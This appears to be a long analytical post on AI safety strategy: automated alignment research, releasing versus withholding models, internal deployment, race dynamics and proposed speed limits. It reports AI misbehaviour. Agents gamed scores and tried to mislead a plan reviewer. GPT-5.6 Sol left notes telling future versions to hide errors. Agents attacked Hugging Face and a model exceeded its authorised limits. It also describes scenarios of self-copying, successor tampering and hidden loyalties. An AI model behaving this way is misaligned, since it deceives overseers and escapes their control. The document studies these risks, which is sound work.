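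For all ten faults, the leading methods beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents had not optimised for. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that a single benchmark may be a poor measure of S.

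Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. On every fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

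For a developer trying to raise S, the most relevant test used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

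The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these attempts produced a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### From known faults to unknown ones

The experiment shows that S might grow quickly for faults that developers can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that developers have no test to optimise for when a fault is unknown, and that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Experiments on those slow-to-appear faults would take much longer, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy training on other tasks.

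Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the larger problem is judgement. Someone has to decide what test results imply about a much stronger system, and human experts may be systematically wrong about this. Using AIs to do the research could make these errors harder to find. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model also miss many of the same things, so a hundred studies by those copies may provide far less evidence than they appear to. The result could be a convincing but wrong assessment that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI meant to deceive anyone.

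Leike thinks a developer can make up for weak judgement by having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repeating an experiment should catch flukes, but the same model may misunderstand the result in the same way again. He also says judgement takes up only a small fraction of his team's research time, but a decision about what the evidence means can determine whether the developer goes ahead, even if it takes little time to make. His team made little progress in 2025 on getting models to do this kind of work reliably.

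Barak doubts there will be a convenient period in which AI can solve alignment but isn't yet in wide use, because AI systems' abilities develop unevenly and several companies are deploying them at once. Solutions also take time to spread. In 1996, researchers already knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore wants developers to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety, instead of counting on a burst of research near the end.

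### One advance for both

Sutskever's technical idea may explain why SSI works on safety and capabilities together. He told Patel that current models are much worse than people at *generalising*, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests. Another student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. The models' resemblance to the first student might explain why they do so well on tests but still make basic mistakes at work.

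He suspects that alignment fails for the same reason. A model's grasp of human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile, and he asked whether both were examples of unreliable generalisation. If so, a better way of learning could make a model more capable and also make its good behaviour hold in situations its developers never tested. Dung and Mai's survey of seven alignment techniques gives this some support, since bad generalisation threatened six of them.

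Generalising well might not be enough, however. People generalise better than any current model, and some use that ability to become very effective criminals. A system could understand exactly what its developers value and still want something else. The spillover from training on insecure code also shows that bad lessons can generalise widely too. Sutskever told Patel that nobody yet knows what effect much better generalisation would have on alignment, and that he couldn't discuss in detail his ideas for achieving such generalisation.

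Even if Sutskever is right, a single advance could raise C much further than S, because he expects the resulting system to become superhuman. Before training a large model, SSI would therefore need to test on small ones whether the new way of learning improves their values as much as their abilities. SSI has published no such test, although he now considers its research ready to scale up.

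## What is gained and lost by holding back release

SSI could publish the results of such a test and still sell nothing. The straight shot means selling nothing before reaching superintelligence, and by November 2025 Sutskever was no longer sure he wanted to follow that plan.

### Sutskever's change of mind

When Patel asked him that month whether the plan was still a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe" and argued both sides. In the plan's favour, he repeated his point from 2024 that a company with nothing to sell stays out of market competition, and added that this spares it some difficult trade-offs.

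He then gave two reasons the plan might change. The practical one was that superintelligence might take a long time, and a company can wait three years for its first product more easily than fifteen. The other was that people benefit from having powerful AI out in the world where they can see it, since he said that reading an essay about what AI will do doesn't compare with watching an AI do it.

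Later in the interview he said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He thinks future AI is hard to imagine, much as young people struggle to imagine being old and frail, and that most people who work on AI can't imagine it. He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, its developers will become far more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act. A company that shows nobody its system until it is finished delays these responses.

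Written evidence may be more persuasive than he allows. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and some of its evidence came from models that no customer had used. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the study changed the minds of experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. However, most of these experts had presumably used Anthropic's released models, which would have made the study easier to believe.

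Sutskever expects even a straight shot to end in a gradual release, so what remains of the original plan is a company with no product that decides for itself when to launch one. It still has no customers to please, but it no longer promises, as it did in 2024, not to sell anything short of superintelligence. Its position is now "Maybe", which seems compatible with almost any release.

### What people learn from a release

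OpenAI is the best-known defender of the opposite policy, iterative deployment, in which a developer releases gradually stronger systems and corrects the faults that users find. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write rules.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It had predicted people's behavior poorly, since by the time it released the full model it had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions. OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it had pictured AGI as a single moment and treated GPT-2 as a rehearsal. It now expects a continuous series of stronger systems, and thinks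 developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one.

Releasing a model can help its developer discover misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the hackers, who had Claude do most of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the targets and published an account of the method. A developer with no users would not have learned how real attackers organise such a campaign. But the hackers had Claude because Anthropic sold access to it, and a few of their break-ins succeeded before the company stopped them.

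Releases also help lawmakers, who find it easier to regulate something they have used. California's law on the largest models took effect about three years after ChatGPT came out. If every developer had taken a straight shot, legislators would have been writing rules for systems they knew only from the companies' descriptions.

### What a release costs

Releases also help rivals. Patel suggested that the first company to work out how to build human-like learners would reveal the method by selling a product. Sutskever replied that rivals wouldn't learn the method but would know that something different was possible, "and that is information". In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. DeepSeek was probably working on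 the idea already, so nobody can say how much time it saved by knowing that the approach worked. Rivals can also collect a model's answers and train their own models on them.

A release gives dangerous abilities to people the developer has never met. The developer can at least withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

Withdrawing a model is difficult even when the developer has the technical means to do it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Most of them preferred GPT-4o. A developer that withdrew a model because of a dangerous flaw might face the same complaints, plus those of businesses whose software had stopped working, and would lose the revenue that pays for its research.

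Releasing a weak system has fairly small downsides and provides useful lessons, but one bad release of a system close to superintelligence could be a catastrophe. That favours releasing weak systems and holding back strong ones. A company on a straight shot holds back both, so it misses the lessons it could learn while the downsides of release are smallest.

SSI could reply that it can learn many of those lessons without releasing anything itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already released hundreds of weaker systems and published some of what went wrong. That argument depends on SSI building a similar kind of system, but Sutskever told Patel that SSI's technical approach is different, and that the approach other companies are taking will "go some distance and then peter out". If he is right, the problems found in their products are a poor guide to the problems SSI's system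 will have.

### Why unreleased is not the same as contained

Keeping a model from customers is much easier than containing it, which means ensuring that it can't affect anything beyond the limits its developer has set. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Claude models that breached other organisations were all being tested at the time, so holding back release would not have prevented these break-ins. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro, though no court has yet tested that figure.

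Containment also makes a model less useful. A model on a sealed computer can't search for papers, run experiments across a data centre or learn a job by trial and error, as Sutskever wants his AI to do. Each connection that makes it more useful to its developer gives it another way to affect the outside world.

### What models do inside a developer

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a rate of 79%, compared with 35% for launching them.

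An agent with this kind of work can affect later models as well as current ones. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI saw this because it was reading the records, and an outsider who tested only the finished model might have missed it.

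Apollo Research gives two examples of what could go wrong before release: a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to alarms. Testers who receive only the model can't check these procedures.

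In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo warned that developers might keep their best systems for themselves, because a system that speeds up AI research may be worth more used internally than sold. Safety rules, meanwhile, focused on release. They feared that a misaligned system could keep shaping its successors unnoticed, and that a company could gain enormous power before any government knew. They wanted developers to set rules for which people and systems may use a model internally, watch for scheming, and share enough information with governments to plan for emergencies together.

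Their first prediction has largely come true at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports that METR saw test scores for three internal models that were better than anything the public had used. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 soon afterwards, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company was already using a later model internally.

The gap matters more as research speeds up. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If a company uses each new model for four months before selling it, the public is four months of progress behind at the old pace. At twice that pace, the public is behind by what used to be eight months of progress, and at three times, by what used to be a year. Under a straight shot there would be no earlier products, so people would meet the company's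 whole advance at once.

### Secrecy and power

In 2023 Sutskever's second worry, after uncontrollable machines, was that the people controlling a superintelligence would use it for their own ends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines this risk. Anyone seizing a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check.

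A small group might use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, which the model might pass on to its successors as it helped to train them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Holding back release most directly helps a company remain the only user of its system. Patel asked Sutskever why the benefits of a human-like learner wouldn't all go to the first company to build one. Sutskever answered that other companies would rush to produce something similar, push prices down and specialise in different kinds of work. But they can respond only once they know the advance exists, and a company on a straight shot would try to keep it secret.

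Selling products doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a developer can sell its second-best model and keep the best. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and tell the public what their systems can do. SSI could take most of these steps without selling a product. Its small size is another reason to take them, because a company of about 50 people has few employees who could refuse or report an improper order.

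### Which laws reach an unreleased model

An American reactor needs a licence to operate whether or not it sells electricity, so even university research reactors need one. Most AI law instead applies to products, though some duties now apply before release.

| Rules | What applies before release | What SSI would owe without revenue or a product |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they manage risks from internal use and send the state summaries; smaller ones still report critical incidents | Incident reports, honest statements about catastrophic risk and protection for whistleblowers, if it trains a large enough model |
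| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Little, because the main duties apply above $500 million in revenue |
| The EU's AI Act | A company planning to sell a very large model notifies the European Commission within two weeks of knowing how large it will be | Probably nothing until it plans to offer a model in Europe |
| The EU's code of practice, which is voluntary | Signatories assess and reduce severe risks throughout development | Nothing unless it signs |

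California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. SSI hasn't said whether it has trained one, though the computing power it is getting from Nvidia could make that possible. If it trains one, the law would bar it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the model, so its promise to keep safety ahead could have some legal weight. The law would also bar it from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger.

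The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for a very large model, at 10²⁵ calculations, but it mostly excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a superintelligence in California and use it there for a year without having to give the EU a safety report, as long as it sold nothing in Europe. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before running a model for its own use.

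### Keeping the model private and opening the evidence

A developer can withhold a product and still share the evidence about it. Anthropic now does this to some extent with its unreleased models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outside evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

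Evaluators can now see much more than they used to. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 remotely, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

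UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. A close equivalent in nuclear power is the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at every American nuclear power plant and, under NRC rules, have the same access as regular plant employees. Plant owners have no say in whether the inspectors come, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it.

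METR published its first detailed findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work that had begun before the October agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had also said the models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR thought they might already have done so. Outside evaluation is meant to test a company's claims in this way, and METR could do it without the public having access to the models.

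Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR listed what it couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's answer to the most important question, how much of the faster progress was due to AI.

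Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant business ties to a laboratory should assess it.

OpenAI's four outside evaluators have narrower access than the "employee-like" kind Altman promised. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. Under terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to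 confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about that model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under terms like these, the public would learn nothing directly about a company that had only internal models.

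Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

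Evaluators need time as well as access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

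SSI could offer METR the same terms Anthropic did in October and still release nothing. It would risk more than Anthropic did, because its unpublished ideas are nearly all it has, and evaluators who understood its system well enough to judge it would also know how it worked. Six evaluators would equal about an eighth of SSI's staff. But Anthropic's terms let a company keep its model designs unpublished, and SSI showed its research to Nvidia when it wanted an investment.

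## What happens when rivals do not wait

Strong evidence that SSI's system was safe would not protect anyone from a less careful company that finished first. Competition also brings SSI's promise to advance as fast as possible into conflict with its promise to keep safety ahead, because keeping safety ahead may require slowing down.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

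Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.5. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.7. The winner has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where *e* stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the other important number, μ, is large, teams differ so much in ability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

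Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

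s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of only 0.3.

The model gives these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
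|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing hostility between them makes the race more dangerous, except where two teams that don't know where they stand already take full precautions. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands has an average chance of winning and a lot to lose by gambling. If it learns that it is weak, or that the race is close, cutting corners becomes more attractive.

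More information and more teams do not always increase the risk. When ability matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When ability matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can reduce the risk slightly, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of many teams is seldom weak. With the importance of ability (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

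The model allows each team one decision and no agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. In their model, racing can go on forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, probably because neither firm can tell whether the other is keeping to it. SSI's secrecy might therefore make a race safer if nobody expects an agreement, but it might also make an agreement harder to reach.

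*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simple game to show how high the risk might have to be for developers to choose caution. Each of two developers is either always careful or always careless, and a careless one may lose everything. If the chance of that is below 51.5%, the only stable outcome is for both to be careless. Above 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be careful. In between, each does best by copying the other. The researchers chose the payoffs that produce these thresholds, so the real thresholds could be different. But a promise that both sides can check would help most in the middle range, because neither would gain by breaking it.

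### How much time a leader can spend

A leading developer can delay its system for safety work and still finish first only if the delay is shorter than its lead. With a four-month lead, it could delay for three months and finish a month ahead, but a five-month delay would put it a month behind a rival, which would then decide how safe the first system is.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how large these leads are. A model typically stays at the top of its capabilities index for about seven weeks, and the best models that anyone can download are about four months behind the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch figures showing that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. Suppose the leader stops for twelve months to work on safety while everyone else continues at the usual pace.

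| Rival | Leader's head start | Position after a twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| The next model to top the index | About 7 weeks | Overtaken more than 10 months earlier |
| The best downloadable model | About 4 months | About 8 months behind |
| The best Chinese model | About 7 months | About 5 months behind |

Seven weeks is a crude measure of a company's lead, because the next model to take first place may come from the same company. Public release dates also understate the lead, since American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead over China for this reason. Even with those two months added, a year's delay would be longer than that lead.

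Faster progress shrinks these leads. If every developer starts improving twice as quickly, a gap in capability that used to take four months to close will take two. But if the leader's AI sped up only the leader's own research, its lead would grow.

A developer that is behind its rivals cannot make the first superintelligence safer by delaying its own. If SSI is six months behind the leader and delays for another year, somebody else will build the first superintelligence.

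A country can delay longer than a single company can before losing its lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader, because they copy methods that already work and train on the answers of American models (*distillation*). The largest American developers have about sixteen times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which by one estimate should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation may cut that lead in half. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

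There is little direct evidence on how much distillation helps, so these estimates could be far off. They also assume that all American developers slow down together. A company that slowed down alone would have much less time, because its closest rivals are American.

### The case for being careful anyway

SSI's best defence is that its rivals may be relying on the wrong methods. Sutskever expects those methods to stop producing large gains. If he is right, the rivals' positions on Epoch's index are a poor guide to who will reach superintelligence first, and SSI could have a long lead that nobody outside the company has noticed. That lead would give it time for a delay that its rivals can't risk.

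But the lead might not last once anyone found out about it. Sutskever told Patel that a success would show rivals that something different was possible, and they have many more people and chips to look for it. SSI would have to do most of its safety work while the discovery was still secret.

A careful developer could also show others a safer method. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that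 its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei's argument is weaker for SSI, which publishes almost nothing for other companies to copy.

An accident or a government order could also halt the leading companies. If SSI had a finished alignment method by then, it would be extremely valuable. But the method would have to work on the other companies' systems, and they would have to stop for long enough to adopt it.

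A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives a more general argument against stopping alone. Suppose a company believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping would then raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%. The argument is sound if the company is right about itself. But several companies can each believe they are the most careful, and by this argument all of them should continue.

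### When the rival is another country

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that even a successful secret project could be dangerous, because a state that feared a rival was about to gain a superintelligence would try to stop it. The state could spy on the project, quietly corrupt its training runs, attack the power stations that supply its data centres or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres themselves. The paper calls the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. The three think this standoff already exists between the great powers, and they want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and letting rivals see enough of their projects to be reassured.

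On this argument, secrecy may help SSI against other companies while making it a target for governments. A small research company could probably avoid attention for a while, but intelligence agencies look for things like the tenfold increase in computing power that SSI announced with Nvidia. A promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities would not reassure a foreign government, which might mainly fear a superintelligence that did exactly what its American owner wanted.

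The deterrent may be unreliable. A missile launch is obvious, but nobody has agreed on which training run would justify an attack. A government might notice a dangerous project too late or sabotage a harmless one by mistake.

### Who has waited

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly matches the rule that a leader can delay only for as long as its lead allows.

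According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI waited after things had gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, it stopped most work with its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Giving up a finished flagship model is a real sacrifice, but thezvi points out that only a day later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with nearly the ability of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

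On 12 September, between those two pauses, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

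A year or two is far more than any one company's lead, so he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with China. He also wanted evaluators to work inside each company and check that it kept its commitments.

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, both agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. But President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. The American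 and Chinese governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

Later that month, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports. SSI did not sign. The accord's most useful effect may be on competition law, which can stop rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop products. According to thezvi, the accord gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards.

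### Choosing a speed limit

One of those standards might measure perplexity. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based partly on that metric. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began solving mathematics problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

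Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, gives one reason perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than other companies' models do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes them look closer to a limit than they are. Measuring perplexity per character would correct for this, but companies would still have to test on the same text.

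Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In the race model, knowing rivals' positions usually adds to the danger, but no company could follow a common limit without sharing similar figures. He did not say where the first limit should be. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to a limit.

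In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a different kind of limit: a law that would make developers wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. The law would also require risk assessments before training or internal use, and let the government block models that testing shows to be unsafe.

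Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the wait to a control rod that would keep the self-improvement loop from speeding up without supervision. If a development cycle takes six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. The actual delay would be smaller because older models could continue the research in the meantime. Anthropic also exempts work on alignment and security, and for now it decides what counts as such work.

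Anthropic has also moved more than 100 staff from capabilities to safety and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that one day after the essay appeared, investors had hardly counted the delay against the company. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October. Lying in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and prosecution, so the company probably did move the date. The prospectus can't show how much the delay will improve safety.

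Even a company that keeps its word may be the wrong one to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous. But he argues that Anthropic is winning that race, and that nobody should entrust Amodei, its chief executive, with so much power. Amodei's answer is legislation, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

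### One rule for every operator

An electricity company that delays its reactor for safety reasons loses money, but it doesn't fall behind a competitor running a reactor without a licence, because the law applies to every operator in the country. The second company to finish a reactor can also sell its electricity as easily as the first, so there was never much of a race in nuclear power.

Fermi's team built the first reactor as part of a race for the atomic bomb. They had meant to build it outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. The Americans feared that Germany was ahead, so Compton let the team build it in the city rather than wait. The team understood its reactor unusually well, but the city was still a worse location. The Americans learned later that German scientists had never got a reactor to work.

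Three proposals would give AI developers a common rule.

| Proposal | What it would do | What inspectors would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing body | Require permission for the most dangerous training and internal use | That every large computing site has declared what it is running |
| A single international project | Put the most advanced work in one jointly run laboratory | That nobody has a rival project, and that no member has taken over the shared one |
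| A treaty halt | Stop work towards superintelligence everywhere | Where the chips are, and that nobody is using them for forbidden work |

**Licensing** is the option closest to nuclear practice. Altman told American senators in May 2023 that he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter bill in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, it would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced models until a new federal regulator existed. Companies that evaded the ban could face liquidation, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

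A regulator could find most large training runs by tracking chips and electricity, because these runs need so much of both. But better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If efficiency triples each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will need a ninth as many in two years. Inspectors would also need to see how companies use finished models, since a model can do dangerous work without another training run. A national licence, like a nuclear regulator's, applies only within the country that issues it. The Soviet Union approved its own reactors, but Chernobyl's fallout reached much of Europe.

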